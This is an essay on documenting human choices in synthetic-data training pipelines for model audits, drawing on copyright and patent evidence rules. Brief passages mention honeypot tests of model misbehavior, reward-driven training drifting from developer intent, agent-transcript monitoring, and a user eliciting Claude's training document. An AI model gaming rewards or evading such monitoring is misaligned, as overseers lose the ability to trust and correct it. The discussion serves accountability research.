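# Recording human judgment in AI-generated training data as evidence for audits and responsibility

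## Why AI-written training data raises a question of accountability

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. For years nearly all of that text came from people: web pages, books, computer code, and answers that paid workers wrote or graded. Developers now get a growing share of it from other language models, and this text is called synthetic data. A written statement of values often guides the model that produces it, and other models grade or discard the results before they are used for training.

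People still decide what the statement of values says, which model does the writing, what the graders look for and how much of the output to use. But nobody writes most of the sentences, and often nobody reads them. If the finished model behaves badly, an investigator may find very little about these human choices in the large amount of machine-written text.

Under copyright law, someone who claims authorship of a work made with generative AI may have to show which creative choices were their own. A developer could keep similar evidence about training by recording each choice as they make it. How useful these records would be depends on how training works and what accountability requires.

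### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) describes the same task for images, where the next element is a pixel. The program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. To reduce the penalty, the program makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After many adjustments the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but this is not yet enough to make it answer questions helpfully or honestly.

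Fine-tuning on examples applies the same penalty to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, typically a user's request followed by a good reply. The model learns to imitate the replies, so whoever chooses them largely determines how it behaves.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from sample replies. A person or a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers only need to recognize a good answer, which is often easier than writing one. The danger is that training pushes the model toward whatever the score measures, even when that differs from what the developer intended.

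AI models now do work at all of these stages. Suppose a developer wants its model to be honest about medication even when the user is hoping for a different answer. The developer writes a constitution, a statement of the values and conduct it wants the model to have, which might include the line "Tell people the truth about risks, even when it disappoints them." A generator, the model that writes the synthetic data, uses that line to write thousands of conversations. In one item of this data, a user asks whether to double up after a missed dose, and the assistant advises against it and explains why. Next, a judge model, which scores or filters another model's outputs, reads two possible replies and gives the frank one 8 points and the soothing one 3. Those points are the reward signal when reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher.

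Real pipelines look much like this. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released its current constitution on January 21, 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*; OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude uses the constitution to produce material that teaches the document, conversations in which it might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. All of these can be used to train later Claude models. Anthropic's earlier method, in use since 2023, was already partly automatic. The model critiqued and revised its own answers against a set of principles, and Anthropic used AI feedback to evaluate outputs.

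Anthropic's alignment researchers have since described three steps that shape Claude's values: training on model-written documents that fit the constitution, fine-tuning on exemplary answers to hard questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. They found that each step lowered the rate of bad behavior in honeypot tests, which are scenarios unlike any in the model's training that tempt it to misbehave. If all three steps can improve a model's values, a fault could presumably have entered at any of them, which makes its source somewhat harder for an investigator to find.

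Other developers work in similar ways. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use, across 14 organizations in the United States. They found that developers were using models to write, label or score data for other models at nearly every stage of development. The practitioners agreed that somebody should check such data, but they struggled to say what makes it good, and most checking amounted to "spot-checking" or "eyeballing." The sample is small, and practice may well have improved since the interviews in the summer of 2024. Still, a person who reads two hundred conversations out of two million has hardly approved the contents, only a procedure.

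Momha argues that synthetic data makes a model's origins harder to trace, because the process that generates it is often opaque and, when a system fails in the real world, an explanation must also cover the gap between the artificial data and reality. But Momha also points out that some generation methods give researchers enough control to produce particular items on purpose and see how a system responds. A web page reaches the training set without any account of why its author wrote it, whereas a synthetic conversation exists because someone, at some remove, gave a generator instructions. Kapania and colleagues similarly note in passing that people design synthetic data too. Without those instructions and the reasons for them, the text has no human author and no explanation, but a developer that keeps both could end up with better-documented training data than the web ever supplied.

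### How much of the work AI now does

Developers also delegate much of the work of building the pipeline to AI. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover only that company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By early November the share was 90%, the Spanish news agency Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

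Who writes the code is a poor proxy for who makes the decisions, since an engineer can make every important choice and leave the typing to a machine. Anthropic released figures that come closer to measuring decisions in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records. The measurement was itself largely done by AI, with one Claude model studying how much AI contributed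 to each task and a separate Claude model assigning the level of automation.

According to the same summary, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

The decisions left to people are mostly about the goal. Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Humans made only two choices, the problem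 and the scoring rubric, but the rubric defined what counted as success in all the agents' later work. If training pipelines develop the same way, there will be fewer human decisions to record, and each will have more influence on the outcome.

### What accountability requires

Researchers on algorithms often use the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a test for whether an official or agency was accountable at all. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

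This definition excludes an actor that volunteers whatever information it likes, because that actor is under no obligation. It also excludes a forum that receives a report but cannot question it, because that forum is only an audience. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if nobody ever imposes any, separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose them itself. An audit office may be able to expose waste but not stop it, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside auditor of AI models could be in the same position, with a regulator or the developer's customers acting on its findings.

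Transparency therefore helps, but it falls short of accountability. Publishing a constitution lets anyone compare a model's behavior with the developer's stated intentions, but it doesn't oblige the developer to answer questions about the difference. The actors in Bovens' definition are individuals or organizations, and a judge model is neither. If anyone has a duty to explain why a judge model discarded a million conversations, it is whoever put the model to work, or the company.

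An actor needs records to explain its conduct. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies Bovens' model to algorithms and distinguishes between records from a system and records about it. Records from a system are logs of its actions, inputs and results, and describe how it ran. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, test criteria and notes. The two kinds overlap when an AI system generates training data for another model, because the generator's logs are both records from the generator and part of the record about the model trained on its output.

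Logs of that kind leave out the reasons for decisions. In the missed-dose example, they could show that the judge model rejected every conversation scoring below 7, but not why the cutoff was 7 instead of 5, or whether anyone had considered 5. Chappidi and colleagues note that software can capture events automatically, while the reasons behind an action usually need human input, such as the short message a programmer attaches to a code change. If an AI agent changes the code, it can also write that message, in which case the stated reason is AI-generated too.

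More recording is not always better. Chappidi and colleagues ask that information be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives it. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August 2026. A faithful log of all of them would be incomprehensible to almost any human reader.

### The proposal

The proposal is that developers keep decision records. A decision record is an entry, made when someone takes a decision that could change the trained model, stating who chose what, from which options, on what evidence and why. Three claims lie behind it:

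1. Decision records help auditors check whether a model is safe.
2. They help with causal attribution, that is, with showing that a particular datum, reward signal or decision produced a behavior.
3. They help assign responsibility, which means deciding which person or organization must answer for the behavior.

These claims are easy to confuse, but any of them could be true while another is false. Suppose the medication model goes on sale and starts telling users that a double dose is fine. The record shows that in March a team leader read fifty sample conversations, rewrote the judge model's rubric to favor warmth, and turned down a colleague's suggestion to involve a pharmacist. An auditor who saw that entry in April could have asked for a test on medical questions. The request would have been sensible even if the new rubric later proved harmless, so the first claim doesn't depend on the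 second.

It is harder to establish what caused the bad advice. The cause might be the new rubric, but it might equally be web pages in the pretraining data, and the record cannot show which. Retraining the model with the old rubric might show it, and the record would at least help investigators decide what to try first.

If the rubric is proven to be the cause, responsibility could still fall on several parties. The team leader chose it, a manager may have set the deadline that left no time to involve a pharmacist, and the company sold the product. A record can show what each of them knew and had the authority to do, but deciding which of those facts matters requires a legal or moral rule. Under some rules, the company would be responsible even if no one ever found the cause.

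Parts of the proposal already exist. Besides copyright law's demand for proof of human choices, the EU's data protection regulation requires organizations to document how they process personal data. The EU's AI Act requires records of how high-risk systems were developed and what their limitations are, along with automatic logs of their operation. Chappidi and colleagues also point to datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which do the same for a model. Other researchers have designed audit trails that link technical events to human approvals. For synthetic data, Kapania and colleagues cite a November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommended that developers document their methods for generating training data and name the models they used. In the medication case, that would identify the model that generated the data, but not the team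 leader or the reasons for the new rubric.

It is unclear whether any developer publishes a complete record of the decisions behind a model. Anthropic has published its constitution in full and lets anyone reuse it. But the constitution is a statement of values, so it doesn't include the prompts used to turn it into data, the filters, the rejected options, or the names of the people who approved these choices.

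The closest evidence on what companies withhold comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation of a different subject, the speed of AI research. METR had extensive access to the company and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Details of how a company trains values into a model may be just as commercially sensitive. If so, the likely reader of a full decision record is an auditor bound to confidentiality. Bovens' definition allows this because it requires a specific forum, but not a public one. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access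 comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

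## What authorship law accepts as proof of human choice

Since people began claiming authorship of works that AI systems drew or wrote for them, copyright officials and judges have had to decide which parts of those works a person chose. They often have little evidence besides the finished work and the person's own account of making it. Patent law has dealt for much longer with the similar question of how to check someone's claim to have thought of an invention. Rulings in both fields suggest what evidence of human choice holds up in a dispute, and some of it would apply to records of how developers train a model.

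### The American rule on human authorship

United States copyright law protects only works with a human author. The leading case began in 2019, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise," a picture made by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. On the form he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine." The U.S. Copyright Office refused the application, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal.

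The Copyright Act never defines the word "author." In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett, writing for the court, reasoned that the rest of the statute makes sense only if authors are people. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights can pass to the author's widow or children, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. Where the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools. A company can count as the author of what its employees make, but Millett read that rule as transferring authorship from a human creator to the employer, so it still requires a human creator. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

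The court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to a work, because Thaler's application claimed no human contribution. Millett wrote that people can still copyright works they make with AI's help, and called disputes about where to draw the line "neither here nor there" when the form listed only a machine as the author. The court also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author.

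Thaler's fallback argument was that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, and the court did not rule on that either. He had raised it only after the Copyright Office's final refusal. Until then he had repeatedly told the Office that the picture lacked human authorship, and the trial judge held him to "the record designed by plaintiff from the outset." Thaler may well have made creative choices, but what he wrote on a form in 2019 kept him from proving it later.

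### Prompts, inputs and edits

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) addresses the question that Thaler's case left open. The report followed an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright can cover AI output. The Office concluded that existing law is adequate and that officials must judge each work on its facts. People get copyright only in the expression they themselves determined.

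Prompts, the written instructions given to a generative model, do not pass this test on their own. Copyright protects the way an idea is expressed, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies an idea and the model determines how it is expressed. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* explains that revising the prompt many times makes no difference, because effort isn't a basis for copyright. But the Office limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology," so better tools could change it.

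People have a stronger claim to authorship when they give the model something they made themselves. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) describes an applicant who gave an AI system a hand-drawn illustration and got back a more realistic version. The applicant gave up any claim to the machine's additions, such as the lighting and the three-dimensional nose and lips. The Copyright Office then registered the human drawing that was still "clearly perceptible" in the result.

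Selecting, arranging or modifying AI output can also count. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the U.S. Copyright Office recognized the author's arrangement of the pictures and text. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the Office goes further in its report for tools that let a user work on one part of an image at a time. It thinks their output "should be copyrightable" if the user controls which elements appear and where, and the changes are creative enough.

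These categories have rough counterparts in training. A constitution line such as "Tell people the truth about risks" works much like a prompt, because it could lead to thousands of different conversations and the person who wrote it did not determine their wording. Sample answers that a person writes and a model imitates resemble the hand-drawn illustration. Discarding some of the generated conversations is a kind of selection, and correcting the others is modification. By the Office's reasoning, a published constitution would be weak evidence that anyone controlled the training data, and the examples, filters and edits would be stronger.

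### The dispute over repeated prompting

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal trial court in Colorado, is the main test of the U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial," which won a state art competition. The Office's main brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), recounts how he made it. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four candidate images. He picked one, had the program generate variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then touched up details in Photoshop, enlarged the picture with other software, and applied to register the whole image.

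Allen asked the court in August 2025 to overturn the Office's refusal. He relies on *Feist* (1991), in which the Supreme Court said that "even a slight amount" of creativity "will suffice." Allen says that choosing the genre, tone, colors and period over more than 600 prompts is well beyond that. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he also relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court recognized the photographer Napoleon Sarony as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image.

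Luck plays a part in many photographs, and photographers still hold copyright in them. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), Allen objects that no court has denied a photographer protection for lacking "sufficient control" over the result. He also cites a 1951 ruling on engravings, which suggested that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may claim the accidental result as his own work.

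The Office agrees that an author may use a machine, and that chance does not by itself rule out copyright. It objects that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, whereas Allen does not claim to have specified how many people appear in his picture or where its light comes from. The Office answers the engraver example by saying that the engraver's own hand made the slip.

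Courts drew similar distinctions long before generative AI. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. A home builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch and approved the result was not an author of the floor plans. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer "in specific detail" could be the author of the combined map, because the printer only had to carry out his directions.

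The Office cites Midjourney's documentation to show how loosely prompts control an image. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye color. Midjourney warned that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake, and that the program randomizes whatever the prompt leaves out.

Allen cites the 624 prompts as proof that he was pursuing a specific vision, while the Office cites them as proof that he could not get what he wanted and had to keep trying until he got something acceptable. The Office adds that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. The Office has the stronger argument, because the number of attempts is consistent with either account. The full sequence of prompts and images might show which account is right, by showing whether the pictures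 moved toward something Allen had described in advance. But Allen refused to hand over his prompts. He said that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works.

Allen probably cannot add his prompts to the record now, because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the information that the agency had. The Office's case concerns only Midjourney as it worked in 2022, and a footnote in the brief sets aside models released since early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The examiner accepted that Allen had added something of his own after Midjourney finished, and the Office was willing to consider registering those additions if he disclaimed the generated image, but he declined.

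The two sides finished their written arguments early in 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). On May 28, Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending. Even if Allen wins, he might not get his registration, because the Office argues that the court could only send the application back for reconsideration.

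IP & Media Law Updates also describes a newer lawsuit with possibly stronger facts. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI tool repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued on May 8, 2026. His photograph is present throughout the image, so it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. Developers have the same difficulty when a model rewrites examples that people wrote, because nobody can neatly divide the resulting sentences into human and machine parts.

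### Cases that turned on the record

Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, had more success with a picture called "A Single Piece of American Cheese." The Copyright Office refused to register it in August 2024, so Keirsey asked for reconsideration and submitted a timelapse video of himself making it. The video showed about 35 edits, in which he marked an area of the image and had the software fill it with new material. In January 2025 the Office registered the picture, but only for his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated parts.

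The picture was the same in January as in August, but the Office now had evidence of how Keirsey had made it. The video may not be the only reason the Office changed its decision, since it finished its report on AI that same month and may have had a clearer policy by then. Still, the examiner could now see each choice next to its effect on the image, which Allen's count of prompts could not show.

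The Office can also cancel a registration based on records of how the work was made. Kristina Kashtanova first registered *Zarya of the Dawn* without telling the Office that Midjourney had made the pictures. When the Office found out, it examined how Kashtanova had worked and replaced the registration with a narrower one that left the pictures out. Allen's application did not mention AI either, and the Office learned that he had used it because the picture had made national news. American copyright registration depends heavily on what applicants choose to disclose.

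Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompting as authorship, but their decisions have also depended on the quality of the record. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognized Li as the author of a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li showed how successive changes to the prompts and settings had turned a first image into the final one, and the court treated those changes as Li's own intellectual contribution. In a dispute over butterfly-shaped children's chairs, however, a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, found too little evidence of creative choice to recognize a copyright. The designer had generated pictures of the chairs with Midjourney but could neither supply original records of the process nor produce the same pictures again.

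The Beijing Internet Court later turned down a claimant who had no original record of making an AI-generated image and offered a reconstruction, which the court rejected as an "after-the-fact simulation." A reconstruction proves very little about how the image was first made, because a person who already has the finished image can work backward to prompts that give something similar.

Some reconstructions are stronger evidence because the original settings were saved. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. Someone who saved the seed, model version, prompts and other settings can run the program again and usually get the same picture. A match links the saved settings to the original work, but it doesn't show who chose them or why. Similarly, a developer that kept its original settings could rerun its training pipeline after an accident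 to confirm what it did, but it would still need other evidence of who made the decisions.

Patent law has the strictest rule of evidence. An inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Conception is a mental act, and people who stand to gain from a patent may misremember it in their own favor. In a dispute, American courts therefore require corroboration of inventors' testimony about their own conception. This might be a dated notebook that a colleague read and signed, a letter, or the account of a witness with no claim to the invention. Judges weigh all the evidence together under a "rule of reason," which requires no particular document. An inventor's own unwitnessed notebook is usually not enough, because it also comes from the inventor.

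Dates of conception matter less than they used to because the United States now generally favors the first inventor to file an application. But corroboration still decides disputes about who the real inventor was or whether one person took the idea from another.

AI has not yet changed this framework. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another of Thaler's cases, a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor. In February 2024, the US patent office told its examiners to use a test meant for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment, and returns to the ordinary question of whether a person conceived the invention. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the two agencies nor the courts have set a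 clear threshold for how much a person must contribute. The patent office also generally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so a thin record of human contribution may go unnoticed until somebody sues.

### The shared rules of evidence

No statute combines these decisions into one test, and Chinese and American officials disagree about whether prompts can make someone an author. They are much closer on what counts as proof. Five rules cover most of the cases:

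1. Name a person. A machine cannot be an author or an inventor, and even a company gets its authorship through the people who work for it. An entry in a training record reading "the pipeline selected these conversations" would fail this test.
2. Point to a specific choice. Keirsey could point to individual edits, whereas Allen described the "tone" and the "big picture." For a developer, "reject every conversation that scores below 7" is specific and "we prioritized honesty" is not.
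3. Make the record at the time. Courts distrust reconstructions, and they may not let a claimant add later what an agency never saw. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* already advises lawyers and their clients to keep a careful record of human input throughout the creative process.
4. Show how the choice led to the result. An edit to a picture is visible at once. In training, a developer can show just as plainly which conversations a new cutoff removed, but showing what their removal did to the model's behavior takes experiments.
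5. Put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. An applicant for copyright has to satisfy the Office first. Once the Office issues a certificate, the law presumes that the copyright is valid, and a challenger has to show otherwise.

The patent rule on corroboration strengthens the third of these. It suits training well because a pipeline's logs usually come from a different source than a team leader's written explanation. If the team leader writes in an entry that a new rubric for the judge model took effect on March 12, an auditor can check the date and version against the logs. Logs don't include the reasons for the change, but a second person can help corroborate those, such as a colleague who attended the meeting and signed the entry.

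Authorship law also offers some guidance on how much to write down. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and could not study a video for each. It normally asks only for a brief statement of what the applicant contributed and what the claim leaves out, and it does not want exact proportions or a list of every tool. It asks for more when something looks doubtful. A developer could likewise write a short entry for each decision and keep the underlying evidence on file for any auditor who wants it. This system would have the same weakness as the Copyright Office's, which is that somebody has to notice when an entry is doubtful.

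### How far the analogy holds

Like AI-assisted art, AI-generated training data does not show which choices were human. A conversation about a missed dose reads the same whether a pharmacist approved it or nobody looked at it. In both settings, someone has to prove the human choice with evidence from outside the work. But people claim authorship for different reasons than they accept blame, and this affects how well the rules of proof work in each setting.

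Artists want credit and may exaggerate their part in a work. The burden of proof is a good check on this, because an artist without evidence gets no copyright. A developer whose model has harmed someone has reason to understate its part instead. If the person making the claim still had the burden of proof, the injured person would have to prove the developer's choices, and the developer would be better off having kept no records.

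Copyright law's limited experience with people who play down their own role isn't reassuring. Thaler said that he had contributed nothing creative, and the courts accepted this. Accepting it was reasonably safe because the admission lost him the copyright. A developer that said the same about its generator would lose nothing, and might escape blame if an auditor accepted the claim.

The best answer is probably to put the burden of proof on the developer, which is in a position to keep the evidence. Regulators could require decision records and allow an auditor or court to assume the worst about gaps in them. Courts can already do something like this when a party destroys documents it had a duty to preserve. Recording decisions when they are made also helps. When the team leader rewrites the rubric to favor warmth, nobody knows yet whether the model will be praised for its manner or tell a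 patient to take a double dose, so an entry written that day is less likely to be slanted than one written after the accident. A cautious company could still write every entry with a lawsuit in mind. Logs could expose a false date, but they wouldn't help auditors detect reasons that are true but uninformative.

Copyright's threshold is also much too low for judging safety. *Feist* requires only slight creativity, so a choice made on a whim can qualify. If the team leader chose the new rubric because it sounded nicer, that might be enough for copyright, but it is a careless way to change how a model talks about medication. Effort doesn't count toward copyright either. The number of prompts Allen entered did not help his claim, whereas an auditor would want to know how many conversations a reviewer read before approving a dataset.

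This is a good reason not to borrow the copyright standard, but it barely weakens the case for borrowing the rules of evidence. Those rules help an auditor with the first task, which is to establish that a particular person made a particular decision. The auditor must then judge whether the person took enough care. That requires evidence that copyright applicants don't have to provide, such as the options the person rejected, the tests they ran and the warnings they received. It also requires a standard from elsewhere, such as the criteria regulators use to decide whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful.

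Control is a harder issue. The Copyright Office says Allen is not the author of the generated image because Midjourney determined the details. A developer could similarly argue that its constitution supplied only ideas, that the generator wrote the conversations, and that the bad advice in them is therefore not the developer's. This might be correct as copyright law, but it would be a strange excuse, because the less a developer controlled, the less it would have to answer for. The law does not generally work like that. The home builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch was not an author of the floor plans, but he could still have to answer for the house. Under product liability law, a company can be responsible for some defects that nobody there intended or foresaw.

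A supporter of decision records can reply that giving up control is itself a decision, and usually a specific one. Someone at the company chose a generator whose output they could not predict. Someone decided to read two hundred of the two million conversations and train the model on all of them. Particular people made those choices on particular dates, even though nobody chose the contents of the unread conversations. Allen's claim that an artist may adopt results outside his control is a weak argument for copyright, and he concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make it yours. But the claim fairly describes what a developer does, because training on the conversations makes them part of the developer's product, whoever wrote them.

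This reply changes what the record should contain, though it does not supply the legal rule that would make the developer answerable. Copyright applicants list the machine-made parts of a work to give up their claim to them, and nobody then needs to know more about those parts. A developer would have to list such parts too, and also record who agreed to leave them to the machine and what, if anything, that person checked.

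## Finding the human decisions in a training pipeline

A developer can say which choices it left to a machine only if it knows which choices its pipeline contained. Engineers make some of them, models make others, and some go unnoticed because nobody thought of an alternative. A decision point is any place where someone or something chooses between options that could change the trained model.

The simplest way to find decision points is to take one finished training example, such as the conversation about the missed dose, and work backward, asking at each step what would have to change for the example to come out differently. The answer might be a document, a model, a prompt, a rule for discarding bad conversations, or a number in a settings file. Somebody chose each of these or let a model choose it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published enough about their methods to try this, though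 Anthropic has said much more about how it makes its training data.

### Constitutional AI

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They took a model trained only to be helpful, gave it requests designed to provoke bad answers, and had it criticize and revise each answer using a written principle. They repeated this several times per answer, drawing principles at random from a list of 16. Fine-tuning on the revised answers produced a less harmful model.

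In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model picked the better one according to another randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues used the judge's choices to train a preference model, which scores an answer by how likely the judge is to favor it. They then used this score as the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still ranked answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. The human decisions about harmlessness were in the setup. The researchers wrote the principles, which they said they had picked in a fairly ad hoc way, and chose which requests to use. They also limited the judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step before deciding, it was nearly always close to certain, so the researchers kept its confidence between 40% and 60% because the trained model behaved better that way. This limit determined how strongly the judge's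 verdicts influenced the final model, but it could easily be left off a list of decisions about values because it looks purely technical.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company came to think models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. Because Claude uses the document to write and rank training data, Anthropic had to make it work as training material as well as a statement of ideals. The company treats it as the final authority, so all other training and guidance should be consistent with it.

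Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. In the missed-dose case, a medical guideline could matter more than anything in the constitution. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it. The first decision point for any model is therefore which documents applied to it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names its authors. The title page of the January PDF lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and the acknowledgments in the web version describe individual roles. Amanda Askell led the work and wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and hard constraints, and led the revision of a draft from fall 2025. Chris Olah drafted much of the material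 on Claude's nature. Claude models commented on drafts and "in many cases" supplied first-draft text for the human authors.

This is more useful to an investigator than a corporate byline because it identifies someone to ask about the honesty section. It doesn't show which sentences Claude originally wrote. Even the document at the top of the pipeline is partly synthetic, so a complete list of decision points must include the human authors' decision to keep those sentences.

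It is harder to find out what has changed. Askell and colleagues expect to revise the document in important ways, and Anthropic has promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website. That version already differs slightly from the January PDF, in which the authors wanted Claude "to be safe, to be a good person," and to help people as a good person would. The web version of the sentence omits "to be a good person." Somebody may have cut the phrase later, or the two versions may have differed from the start, and there is no change log at the top or bottom of the page. The difference is probably trivial, but Anthropic uses the document to generate training data, and a reader can't tell who introduced the difference or why.

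Anthropic had also used a version of the constitution in training before publishing one. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. An auditor of Opus 4.5 would need that text, which may not match the version Anthropic published in January 2026.

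Anthropic keeps a much better history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, than of Claude's constitution. It posts old versions of the policy with their effective dates and redlines showing the edits. Between late April and early July 2026, it issued three new versions this way. It could presumably do the same for the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also proposes that Anthropic always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus about changes, and say so publicly if it overrides either of them.

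### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI wrote the spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, whereas Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude. OpenAI calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It trains models toward the spec and tests them against it, but tries to leave out the training recipe, because the recipe may change while the desired behavior stays the same.

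An investigator can therefore use the Spec to learn what OpenAI wanted, but will learn little from it about how OpenAI made the data. OpenAI mentions deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about written policies before they answer, but calls it an incomplete solution. The Spec also usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models. A model might depart from the Spec because its training hasn't caught up, because training accidentally taught it something else, because nobody covered the situation, or because it learned the right answers for the wrong reasons. The investigator would need to examine a different decision in each case.

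Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. This process may well be careful, but it doesn't meet the first rule for evidence that authorship law suggests, which is to name a person.

OpenAI keeps a better change history. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would publish new versions regularly on the code-hosting site GitHub. The version of October 29, 2026 has its own dated web address. With *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also added guidance on using context and removed much of its detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core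 Values* (2026).

Because the old text was public, outsiders could check the revision. Mowshowitz had someone prepare a comparison of the two versions for *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found many small edits, most of them improvements, and a philosophy much like the old one. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Choosing examples is also a decision point, and possibly a more important one now that OpenAI has removed some of the detailed rules. A document with broader values and fewer rules leaves more of the detail to examples, prompts and graders.

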